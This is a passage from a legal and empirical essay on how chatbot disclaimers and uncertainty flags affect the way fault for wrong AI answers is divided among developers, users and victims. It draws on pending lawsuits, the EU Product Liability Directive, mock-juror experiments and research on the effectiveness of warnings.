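The ruling protects developers from injured users' claims less than it may seem to. Riehl didn't believe the output and Walters lost nothing, whereas the woman on blood thinners believed the answer and lost $100,000. Riehl was also cautious partly because he knew the model's data ended before the lawsuit began. That was a good reason to doubt its summary of that lawsuit in particular, so the information worked more like a flag on that answer than a general disclaimer.

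Defamation is also an exception to the usual pattern for injured third parties. In *Walters*, warnings shown to the user helped defeat a claim by someone who had never seen them, because false words do little damage to a person's reputation if the reader doesn't believe them. Goldman warns that if disclaimers are enough to prevent liability, this category of lawsuit is "moot." AEI takes a more favorable view, arguing that the decision encourages companies both to warn repeatedly and to invest in reducing errors. The court did credit both, but warnings are far cheaper, and the court did not say how much error reduction would be enough.

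### Claims now before the courts

Several pending cases are closer to the worked example. A Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he says he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. If the case reaches a verdict, the jury may have to divide the fault between the pastor, for trusting the chatbot, and OpenAI.

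Florida's cut-off could bar his claim entirely, while California's rule would only reduce what he receives. Suing in a California court does not by itself determine which state's rule applies.

OpenAI has already blamed a user in a different kind of case, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. It cited terms that forbid using the service for self-harm, require parental consent for minors, and have users agree not to treat output as their only source of factual information.

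Companies routinely plead every defense they might need. A use that breaks the terms of service isn't automatically a "misuse" in law. Product liability generally covers uses that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, even if it advised against them. A developer that knows many people ask its chatbot about their health will struggle to argue that a medical question was unforeseeable.

In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately, after Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable," citing examples such as dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The same week, private claimants filed four more injury suits in San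 Francisco, adding to a dozen earlier ones by the same advocacy group.

User fault should matter much less in the state cases, because a state suing over deceptive marketing does not have to show that each customer was careful. A disclaimer may still help OpenAI argue that it warned the public about errors. But under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy on deception, which has influenced many state courts, accurate fine print does not necessarily correct a misleading main message. States could use these suits to punish a company for advertising reliability while disclaiming it, which ordinary negligence claims do only indirectly.

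### Statutes that limit the contract defense

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This would rule out Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But the law expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's comparative fault, so a developer can still argue that the user was at fault.

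The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, goes further. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Companies are liable for defects without proof of negligence, and their contracts cannot exclude or limit that liability. A clause putting all use "at your own risk" therefore has no effect on a claim under the directive. According to the preamble, warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe, which is much the same principle as in comment l.

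The directive nevertheless lets courts reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. A disclaimer that has no effect as a contract term may therefore still be evidence that the user should have checked. The directive does not specify how much weight a general disclaimer should carry as evidence of this kind. A third party's fault, by contrast, does not reduce what the developer owes the victim, so in the father's case the developer would owe the full $100,000 even if his daughter had been careless.

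The directive has gaps that matter for chatbots. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses. Its preamble also excludes information as such from the definition of a product. Lawyers will presumably argue about whether a wrong answer is a defect in the software or merely bad information, as they did about a newspaper in the horseradish case. But courts can order companies to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if they refuse, so a developer cannot easily keep its reliability scores out of a case.

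Britain has left the EU and will not apply the new directive. The taskforce thinks strict product liability there is probably relevant only when AI is part of a physical product, such as a household appliance. A British chatbot user will therefore usually have to prove negligence. But the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* prevents a business from using a consumer contract or notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and other exclusions must be fair. Under section 65, a consumer does not voluntarily accept a risk merely by agreeing to such a term or knowing about it. A court can still reduce damages for the user's carelessness under the 1945 Act.

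American law is similar for injuries. Under section 18 of the 1998 Restatement, disclaimers and waivers cannot bar or reduce an otherwise valid product liability claim for personal injury from a new product. Contract terms have more force when the loss is only financial. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for American users capped its liability at $100 or the previous year's fees, whichever was greater. If a court enforced that cap, a user of the free version who lost $1,000 could recover at most $100, however the jury divided the fault.

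### Where a disclaimer still matters

| Claim | What a general disclaimer can do | Nearest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn | Defeat the claim if adequate, though it may be too vague or too easy to miss | *Benavides*, about a car |
| Design defect | Little, if the claimant proves that flags were a reasonable alternative | *Benavides*, about a car |
| Ordinary negligence | Support an argument that the developer took care and the user did not | None on an injured chatbot user |
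| Negligent misrepresentation | Show that the company accepted no responsibility or that relying on the answer was unreasonable | *Moffatt*, with no disclaimer in evidence |
| Defamation | Help show that readers would not take the output as fact | *Walters*, with a reader who did not believe it |
| State deception claims | Support a defense, unless the company's marketing contradicts it | Cases pending |

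A disclaimer therefore probably protects a developer most against users who lose money and least against injured bystanders. Injured users fall in between. The developer usually cannot hold them to a waiver, and they may have a strong design claim, but in most American states the developer can still argue to a jury that they were partly at fault for not checking. The earlier assumption that a disclaimer leaves the developer with 40% of the fault is plausible for these users' negligence claims, but 40% may be too low for their design claims.

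No ruling has established the percentage by which a disclaimer or a user's carelessness reduces damages, and out-of-court settlements may delay one for some time. Until a jury hears a case in which a user believed a wrong answer, was injured, and had only a general disclaimer as a warning, developers and their insurers will have to guess how much that disclaimer reduces what they owe. A cautious company can respond by adding better uncertainty signals or more disclaimers, and disclaimers are much cheaper.

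## How mock jurors divide fault when an AI system errs

There is no verdict to go by yet, so the best evidence on how jurors would divide fault comes from mock jurors in invented cases. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published an experiment with 199 Americans recruited from the survey site Prolific. Each participant divided the fault for a $100,000 loss in two of four short scenarios about generative AI.

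In the first story, a scammer plays a cloned voice recording to convince a man that kidnappers have his wife. In the second, a man falls ill after a friend gives him an AI-generated diet plan along with the friend's own advice. In the third, a chatbot reproduces parts of an unpublished novel that an editor had uploaded. In the fourth, an AI agent deletes a shop owner's records while fixing a neighbor's website. Each story has a victim, a user, and a company that both developed and deployed the AI system.

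Participants first divided the fault among those three parties and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Finally, participants learned how the law turns percentages of fault into money and answered a third time, with an on-screen calculator showing what each side would pay or receive.

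### Where the AI system's share goes

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one of them. They did this much more often for the leaked novel (40% of answers) than for the diet plan (under 10%).

Once participants could no longer blame the AI system, they had to reassign its share. Nguyen and colleagues call any part that goes to the victim or the user instead of the company "blame leakage". They illustrate it with three participants who all began by assigning 10% of the blame for the leaked novel to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI system.

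| Division without the AI system | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1: the company takes the AI system's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Benchmark 2: all three shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The looser measure of leakage uses the first benchmark. The second and third participants both count as leaking blame, because the author and the editor ended up with more than they started with. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had given the AI system some fault, or 73%. The stricter measure uses the second benchmark, so only the third participant counts. By that measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. (It leaves out two answers that had put all the fault on the AI system, because there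 was nothing to rescale.)

The 73% figure depends on the view that a company should answer for everything its AI system does, much as an employer answers for an employee. That is a reasonable view, but someone who scales up the other three shares in proportion hasn't become harsher toward the victim. The 27% figure is better evidence that people shift blame, but the victim's share grew by this measure in only 13 answers. No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI system still on the list, so some of these changes may just be second thoughts.

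These revisions can cost victims large amounts. Under pure comparative fault, the second participant's revision costs the author $2,000 and the third's costs him $15,000.

### A diet plan with a warning

Of the four stories, the diet story is closest to the case of the woman who asked about a painkiller. Mr. V, who has obesity, asks his fit friend Mr. U for a way to lose weight quickly. Mr. U gets a diet plan from a chatbot, which warns that anyone with a kidney condition should see a doctor before following it. Mr. U passes on the plan and the warning, and also suggests a weekly 24-hour fast. Mr. V knows he has a kidney condition but follows the diet and fasts without seeing a doctor, and the fasting puts him in hospital.

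Participants put an average of 64% of the fault on Mr. V in the second phase. This doesn't confirm the 60% that the worked example assigns to a user who ignores a disclaimer, although the figures are close, because the chatbot's answer in this story was right. Mr. V's doctor testified that the diet was safe, and medical tests showed that the fasting, which was the friend's idea, did the damage. The researchers wrote the story so that the company had no causal role and should get 0% of the fault, and 49 of the 54 participants for whom they report this gave it 0%.

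The warning named a condition that Mr. V knew he had and included instructions on what to do about it, so it was more specific than a general disclaimer. It wasn't an uncertainty signal, because it gave no indication of how likely the plan was to be wrong. Every participant saw the same warning, so the experiment can't show how much of the 64% was due to it.

The procedure may also have pushed the figure up. The comprehension questions used one-line statements about each party, one of which said that Mr. V "should have been careful with his own health." In a trial, his lawyer would have disputed that. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree and worked alone from a one-paragraph story, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and have to persuade each other.

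### Whether jurors work around the cut-offs

The third phase tested whether people change their percentages when they learn how these affect the victim's compensation. A third of the participants learned only the proportional rules, pure comparative fault and several liability. The others learned one rule with a sudden jump: the complete bar, a 50% cut-off, joint and several liability, or joint and several liability that starts at 51% fault.

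Participants who had learned a rule with a jump moved across a threshold in only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the comparison group. None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself, but taken together they raised the share of outcomes on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

Nine of the ten changes helped the victim, and no participant who explained one of those nine mentioned the money. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same reasons as before. Another, who had learned that any fault would completely bar recovery, cut the author's fault from 20% to zero after deciding that he could not have foreseen what the editor would do.

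Real verdicts suggest a much larger effect. *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes* (Best and Donohue, 2012) compared 823 jury findings from 2001 and 2005, some from states with pure comparative fault and the rest from states with a 51% cut-off.

| Claimant's share of fault | Pure comparative fault (388 cases) | 51% cut-off (435 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
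| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| 51–100% | 21.9% | 7.6% |

Almost all of the juries in the second group probably knew about the cut-off, and Best and Donohue conclude that many of them lowered the claimant's share to avoid leaving an injured person with nothing. Some of the gap must exist because people who are mostly to blame don't bother to sue in those states. But if that were the whole explanation, all the lower bands would have grown in proportion, and the 0–39% band would have risen from 50% to about 59%. It rose only to 52%. Most of the extra findings are between 40% and 50%, where a sympathetic jury would put them.

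The experiment may have found so much less for several reasons. Only 27 of the 69 answers from people who learned of the 50% cut-off had put the victim's share of fault between 50% and 70%, the range in which a small change could keep the claim from being barred. Three of those 27 moved below the cut-off. The researchers also reminded participants of their earlier answers, which probably encouraged them to stay consistent. A real jury usually hears about the cut-off before it settles on a number, and has the injured person in the room.

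If Best and Donohue are right, cut-offs discourage flags less than the worked example suggests. In that example, users who saw only a disclaimer were 60% at fault and recovered nothing, so adding flags raised the developer's bill from zero to $90,000. If juries in a state with a 51% cut-off instead lower those users' share to exactly 50%, the developer pays half of $450,000, or $225,000, with a disclaimer. With flags it still pays $90,000, assuming juries don't also lower the share of users who ignored a flag, so flags save it $135,000. If only two in five juries did this, the developer's average bill would be the same with or without flags. Under the complete bar, a jury would have to go much further and find the user entirely blameless for the user to recover anything.

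### Doctors who follow or overrule an AI system

Several experiments have tested whether lay people think a doctor was careless to follow an AI system's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer ran the first with 2,000 American adults (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated it with 1,202 Americans and extended it to Germany (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). In their scenario, a hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, and the doctor accepts or rejects the advice. The patient is harmed in every version.

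The Americans rated how reasonable the doctors were on a seven-point scale. Doctors who accepted standard advice averaged 5.45, and those who rejected it averaged 4.74. When the advice was unusual, doctors who accepted it averaged 5.16 and those who rejected it 5.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people did not think a doctor careless just for relying on an AI system, even when its advice departed from normal practice and the patient was harmed. This is mildly encouraging for injured chatbot users, although the system in the story was an established hospital tool and a trained doctor had considered its advice.

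What happens when someone overrules a machine's warning is more relevant to flags. In 2025, a team led from Brown University asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on a radiology news site, gives the share who sided with the patient in each version:

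| What participants read about the AI system | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the problem too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It missed the problem too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found the problem, but 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Mock jurors judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for overruling a correct alert, which supports the assumption that jurors will be hard on a user who ignores a flag. But in the brain bleed case, the effect disappeared when participants learned that half of the alerts were false. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that without such information, people tend to think of AI as "magic" that gets everything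 right.

A chatbot user's lawyer could use the same kind of evidence. In the worked example, 600 of the 1,000 flags mark correct answers, a false alarm rate of 60%. If jurors who heard this put 60% instead of 90% of the fault on users who ignored a flag, the developer's bill with flags would rise from $100,000 to $130,000 under pure comparative fault. Flags would then save the developer $50,000 instead of $80,000.

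Jurors also seem to give credit for checking, even when the check fails. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 participants in which the radiologist again dismissed a correct alert. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before the alert. Jurors might be similarly lenient toward a user who had called a pharmacist and received bad advice. But most users who ignore a flag will have checked nothing, so jurors may judge them more harshly than a radiologist who at least looked at the scan.

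All these participants were judging a professional who had harmed someone else, whereas an injured user is the one asking for money. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors were suspicious of injured people who sued companies but also held companies to a higher standard than individuals. In a claim against a chatbot developer, the suspicion would help the developer and the higher standard would help the user.

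### The experiment nobody seems to have run

The argument that counting user fault rewards disclaimers depends on how jurors would treat three users: one who saw a general disclaimer, one who ignored a flag, and one who saw no flag on a chatbot that uses flags. No published experiment appears to compare these cases, so the 60%, 90% and 10% in the worked example are guesses.

Older research on ordinary products offers some help with the first figure. *Effects of Warnings on Responsibility Allocation* asked people to divide responsibility for accidents among the manufacturer, the retailer and the consumer. In two experiments, consumers received 76% to 94% of the responsibility when the product carried a warning and 41% to 68% when it did not.

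If a chatbot disclaimer worked as well as those warnings, the developer's share of fault would be at most 24%. That could put it below about 22%, where flags increase the damages the developer pays even under pure comparative fault. But product warnings often name a particular danger, and "ChatGPT can make mistakes" does not, so a disclaimer probably has a smaller effect.

*The Clinician's Veto* (2026) comes closest to testing flags. Clinicians judged four cases in which an AI agent issued a prescription with either high or low confidence. In two cases the agent acted alone without disclosing its confidence, and in the other two it disclosed its confidence and referred the prescription to a clinician. When the agent acted alone, respondents gave the AI organization slightly more responsibility if the agent's confidence was high than if it was low.

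A developer might have expected the reverse, since a low score that nobody sees looks like a concealed warning. The result is a small reason to think that a record of the system's uncertainty would hurt the developer less in court than its lawyers might fear. But jurors are not clinicians, and a lawyer for the injured person would present the hidden score much less neutrally than the study did. The study also can't isolate the effect of a flag, because a clinician also reviewed the decision in the cases that displayed the agent's confidence.

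Other experiments on blame leave the same gap. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that participants on average blamed the developer more than the human user or the AI system, though this varied strongly with the version of the story they read. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a study of a fictional legal decision, notes that people might judge responsibility differently if someone had disclosed that the AI system lacked crucial information, and that testing this would require a new experiment.

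Such an experiment would be cheap. Researchers could give the painkiller story to several hundred people, change only the message on the screen, and ask them to divide fault by percentage. Adding the flags' false alarm rate to some versions would show whether that information helps users as much as it helped the radiologist.

### Making one defendant pay the whole award

Based on their results, Nguyen and colleagues propose applying joint and several liability whenever two or more parties have carelessly deployed or used generative AI and together caused a single accidental harm, even in states that have otherwise limited or abolished that rule.

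In the third participant's verdict on the leaked novel, the author was 25% at fault, the company 30% and the editor 45%. Under several liability, the company owes $30,000, and if the editor has no money, the author gets nothing more. Under the proposal, the company could owe the editor's share too, for a total of $75,000. The author would then no longer lose money because blame moved from the AI system to an editor who can't pay, but his damages would still be reduced by the 15 percentage points of blame that moved to him.

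Jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company to make sure the victim gets paid. Among participants in the experiment who learned about joint and several liability, 58 answers initially gave the company no fault, and only two of those changed to give it some. This is fairly reassuring, but one of the two changes raised the company's share from 0% to 10%, which would let the victim collect $90,000 from it instead of nothing.

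Nguyen and colleagues point out that Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some environmental harms. They accept that the rule could be costly for small developers and slow innovation, but think stronger incentives to prevent harm would justify these drawbacks.

A more basic objection is that the proposal does nothing for users who injure only themselves. It would help the father who took a painkiller on his daughter's advice, because the developer could no longer reduce what it owed him by pointing to her carelessness. The woman who took the pills herself has only one defendant, and the court would still reduce or refuse her award because of her own fault.

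## Whether general warnings change what people do

If a court reduces the award of the woman on blood thinners because a disclaimer told her that the chatbot can make mistakes, it assumes that the disclaimer gave her a real chance to be more careful. Researchers have studied warnings on products such as medicines, alcohol and cigarettes for about six decades, and have found that they often change behavior. A few researchers have now tested chatbot disclaimers, but there is much less evidence on these, and most of it is discouraging.

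### Where a warning can fail

*Warnings and Disclosures* (Andrews, 2011), a chapter in a US Food and Drug Administration guide, describes a model by the psychologist Michael Wogalter. In this model, a warning comes from a source, such as a manufacturer, and reaches people through a channel, such as a label. They then have to notice it, understand it well enough to remember it, believe it, feel motivated to act, and act. A failure at any stage can make the warning useless. If 80% of the people who reach each of these five stages get through it, about a third will act on the warning.

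Many warnings fail because people don't look at them. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* describes eye-tracking studies in which viewers often never looked at the health warnings in alcohol and tobacco advertisements. Those who did look spent very little of their viewing time on them. The warnings were small, black-and-white blocks of text, which in one sample filled 3.2% of the advertisement. The warning under a chat window is not much more noticeable, and the woman in the example never read it.

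People understand short warnings better than long ones, and Andrews puts the limit at about ten words. They also understand specific information better than general advice such as "consult your doctor." At seven words, ChatGPT's disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info," is easy to read but very general.

Familiarity with a product can make its warning harder to believe. Frequent drinkers are likely to know what the warning on a bottle says, but they find it less believable than occasional drinkers do. According to Visual Expert, a consultant's website, people disbelieve drug warnings because most have taken the same or similar drugs before without any ill effect. Latin gave much the same explanation for products in general.

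Motivation depends partly on fear, but people also need to believe that the precaution works and that they can take it. Andrews notes that warnings often neglect both beliefs. A cigarette warning that includes the number of a quitting helpline gives smokers something to do. The AI warning "Check important info" doesn't say where to check or how to decide what is important.

Even a warning that changes behavior may not reach the people who need it most. Six months after a warning label appeared on alcohol in the United States, pregnant women who drank lightly, and were not considered at risk, had cut down slightly.

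### How much product warnings achieve

*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), the largest of several meta-analyses, combined 243 results from 66 articles. It expressed them as correlations, where 0 means that the label made no difference and 1 would be a perfect relationship. It separated labels meant to make people cut down on a product or stop using it, like those on cigarettes, from labels about using a product safely.

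| Outcome | Labels about cutting down or stopping | Labels about safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgment | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Behavior | 0.18 | 0.39 |

If half of a group saw a label and half of the whole group behaved safely, a correlation of 0.39 would mean that about 70% of those who saw the label behaved safely, compared with about 30% of those who didn't. With a correlation of 0.18, the figures would be 59% and 41%.

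The figures for cutting down or stopping mostly shrink from stage to stage, as we would expect from Wogalter's model. The figures for safe use also shrink until the last row, which shows the largest effect of all. People seem to follow some safety instructions without changing their minds much about the danger, although the rows may draw on different studies.

This helps developers, because "Check important info" is an instruction about safe use. But a label that tells people to wear gloves asks for one easy action that makes sense every time. Someone who checked every chatbot answer would lose much of the benefit of using the chatbot.

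An earlier meta-analysis by Jennifer Argo and Kelley Main (2004) looked at what makes warnings work better. As Andrews summarizes it, people paid more attention to vivid warnings, to warnings on the product itself, and to warnings on products they didn't know well. A plain sentence in the terms of service of an app someone uses every day has none of these features. None of the factors studied affected comprehension. Andrews also describes a meta-analysis of 15 studies in which warnings increased safe behavior overall, but the effect varied widely, and in a few studies the warnings backfired.

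The strongest effect in the 2017 analysis, a correlation of 0.49, came from labels that were part of a wider campaign, so people already had the message in mind when they saw the label. AI companies would have to advertise their products' errors to get the same benefit.

### The same warning on everything

Viscusi, who defended warnings against Latin's criticism, also complained that important ones get lost among the rest. Drug labels show how long lists of warnings can get. Jon Duke and colleagues counted the side effects on 5,602 American drug labels from December 2009. Psychiatric News' *Drug Labels Suffering From Information Overload* reports that the median label listed 49 and the longest listed 525. About one label in ten listed more than 150. The FDA issued guidelines in 2006 to discourage exhaustive lists, but Duke and colleagues saw no sign that the guidelines had reduced what they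 called "overwarning." The most commonly dispensed drugs had longer lists than the others.

The leaflet in the painkiller's box warned the woman about the exact combination that injured her, but she might have had to find that warning among dozens of others. Still, Duke's team counted warnings and did not test how people respond to them.

Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings*, are more worried about warnings that don't separate large risks from small ones. They imagine an alarm that sounds the same for a wolf and for a puppy. Puppies are much more common, so people soon ignore it.

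Robinson and colleagues' main example is California's Proposition 65, which covered more than 800 chemicals by 2018. A product needs a warning if a lifetime of exposure carries a cancer risk above 1 in 100,000. The risk from smoking is more than 10,000 times that threshold. Viscusi tested the wording in Illinois, with the state's name changed, and 69% of consumers thought it described a risk equal to the one in the 1966 cigarette warning. So people who notice such a warning may be far too frightened, and Robinson and colleagues expect that people who see it everywhere will stop noticing it. They describe part of this argument as speculation.

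A blunt warning can also do harm when people obey it. In 2001 the FDA advised pregnant women and other women of childbearing age to avoid fish high in mercury, but noted that seafood was an important part of their diet. Affected households bought less seafood of every kind. One analysis estimated the resulting health loss at about $30 per household, whereas switching to fish with less mercury would have produced a gain of about $587. Chatbot users who take a disclaimer seriously face a similar problem, because they can only trust every answer less, even though 95% of the answers in the worked example are right.

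The evidence on whether repeated warnings make people careless is mixed. In *Crying Wolf or Ever Vigilant*, Main and Darke (2020) varied the number and strength of the warnings people saw for one set of products, then measured how they responded to a warning about something different. Earlier warnings made people more careful, apparently by putting them in a self-protective frame of mind. This is strong evidence against the claim that warnings always lose their effect, but it is less relevant to a single sentence that appears beside thousands of answers from the same chatbot. Andrews reports that repetition is most likely to weaken a warning when it brings false alarms or no immediate harm follows. In the worked example, a user sees 19 disclaimers beside right answers for every one beside a wrong answer.

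Identical warnings also give producers little reason to make their products safer. Since 2006, American nutrition labels have had to state how much trans fat a food contains. Many manufacturers changed their recipes, and between 2003 and 2012 consumption fell by about 78%. Robinson and colleagues caution that lawsuits, local bans and bad publicity may have contributed, but they think competition mattered too, because a producer could win customers by removing the fat and showing the change on the label. A chatbot developer that halves its error rate still displays the same disclaimer, which doesn't show customers the improvement.

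### Medical students and the ChatGPT warning

The most direct test of ChatGPT's own warning comes from Turkey. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, the researchers showed an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. About half of the students also saw a prominent warning that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." All the students could then change their answers.

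Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. A warning would be expected to lower this rate, but the difference is tiny and could easily be due to chance.

The students already gave ChatGPT's advice little weight, though, so a disclaimer had little room to make them more cautious. On a scale where 0 means ignoring advice and 1 means adopting it completely, they averaged 0.15, compared with about 0.30 in earlier research on advice. The experiment was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. If 15.3% of students change their minds without a warning, the share with a warning could be anywhere from about 8% to 32%, given the reported uncertainty.

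The cases were ambiguous by design, so the experiment tested whether a warning makes people resist advice, not whether it helps them find errors. The only hint that the warning might encourage thought was that, among students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of the warned group tended to explain why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others. This difference might also be due to chance.

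Patients may not react the same way. The students had medical training and had committed to an answer before they saw ChatGPT's. The woman who asked about a painkiller had no opinion of her own, so a warning could more easily change what she did, but she was also less able to judge the answer she received.

### Doubting an answer and checking it

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people respond to AI errors, distinguishes skepticism, verification and reliance, which studies often treat as one. In the woman's case, skepticism would mean suspecting that the answer might be wrong. Verification would mean checking it, perhaps by calling a pharmacist, though the check might not expose the error. Reliance would mean taking the pills. The review concludes that general warnings are among the easiest measures for a company to adopt but have the weakest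 and most mixed effects.

Disclaimers are meant mainly to make people skeptical, but skeptical people often still accept false claims. In one experiment in the review, a warning about AI as a source of information made people trust AI less in general, but specific false claims from an AI system influenced them just as much. In another, researchers planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded what 77 people did with them. People who relied too much on the chatbot tended to copy whole paragraphs, and some hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway.

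It is usually hard to tell where a disclaimer failed. All 18 studies listed in the review examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. A jury would care where the disclaimer failed, because someone who acts on a wrong answer may have never noticed the warning, noticed it but had no way to check the answer, or not bothered to check, and only the last is clearly careless.

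The review also found few studies of the systems that matter most here, such as a pharmacy's own chatbot. People may be less skeptical of an answer from a familiar brand, but nobody seems to have tested this properly.

### When a disclaimer did help

The best evidence in favor of disclaimers comes from an experiment with 400 Americans. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave them two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered each question themselves, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers picked the advice at random, so it was often wrong, and paid a small bonus for correct answers.

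About 100 participants saw the same disclaimer at the end of every piece of advice. It began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem." A control group saw the advice alone. Two other groups saw different designs, one of which highlighted uncertain words.

Bo and colleagues measured how often people followed advice that would improve their answer, then divided this by how often they followed advice that would not. If someone follows 60% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means they can't tell good advice from bad. Of the three designs, only the disclaimer clearly raised this ratio on the LSAT questions. People who saw it followed less bad advice and more good advice.

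On the jar task, the disclaimer made people give the advice less weight but didn't make them better at telling good estimates from bad ones. Their final answers weren't significantly more accurate than the control group's on either task.

A likely reason for the difference between the tasks is that everything needed to check an LSAT answer is on the page. A reader told to verify the answer can go back to the question and look for a flaw in the argument, but nobody can count the beans in a photograph when most of them are hidden. If so, a general warning can help people who are able to check but might not have bothered, and it does little for people who can't. The woman with the painkiller is in between, because she couldn't find the error by rereading the answer but could have called someone who knew.

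The conditions also favored the disclaimer. It was part of the advice, so people were more likely to see it than a line under a chat window, and they saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues suspect that it would work best for new or occasional users, because regular users would learn to ignore it. They do cite another positive result, from earlier classroom research in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on wrong answers.

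### Whether disclaimers increase trust

Some critics claim that a disclaimer can increase trust by making the system seem honest. The evidence is weak. In *The Transparency Trap*, 52 people, most of them highly educated, gave 378 ratings of short passages about finance, medicine and AI. The passages either had a disclaimer in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top, or had no disclaimer. How the disclaimer was displayed had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them.

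On that measure, a five-point scale, people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12, while those who saw the banner rated it at 3.26. Since people reported being moderately influenced by a warning they never saw, the ratings are very little help in judging the effect of the real warnings. The claim about increased trust rests on written comments, including one from a participant who said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. Disclaimers may well increase some people's trust, but the study doesn't establish that this happens often.

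People do become more cautious when they see a system fail. Paderborn University's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which participants trusted an AI system less as its advice got worse, and their trust didn't fully recover when the advice improved. Chatbot users rarely see failures so clearly, since a wrong answer about a contract or a medicine may not cause trouble for months, if ever.

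### A warned user who could not take care

Developers can accept all of this and still argue that an injured user was careless. A user isn't excused just because most people ignore disclaimers. Product warnings do change behavior, sometimes by a lot, so it isn't absurd to expect people to respond to them.

A disclaimer shows that the user had notice of possible errors, but not that she could have avoided the harm. The woman could have called a pharmacist, while the tenant facing eviction might not have been able to afford a lawyer. Both saw, or could have seen, the same disclaimer, so a court can't infer from it that either of them could have taken precautions.

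If courts do draw that inference, a disclaimer can save a developer money without preventing any injuries. Suppose that the users in the worked example would check one answer in ten with or without a disclaimer, and so lose $450,000 either way, and that juries would put 90% of the fault on a developer that gave no warning but 40% on one that posted a disclaimer. Under pure comparative fault, the disclaimer cuts the developer's bill from $405,000 to $180,000. Under a 50% cut-off, it cuts the bill to zero, and under both rules users bear the whole difference.

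The same research can hurt an injured user in a failure-to-warn claim. It weakens the presumption that people heed warnings. If she argues that a clearer disclaimer would have changed what she did, the developer's lawyers can cite Kıyak's study of medical students against her. She would do better with a design claim, which doesn't depend on a better disclaimer. A developer that knows how little its disclaimer changes behavior will also find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen people acting on unchecked answers.

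## Whether uncertainty shown with an answer changes what people do

Unlike a disclaimer, a flag on the painkiller answer would show the woman on blood thinners what to check, but it helps only if she acts on it. The worked example assumes users check three of every four flagged answers. In experiments, people respond when an AI system expresses doubt about a particular answer, but usually much less than the example assumes, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

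### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

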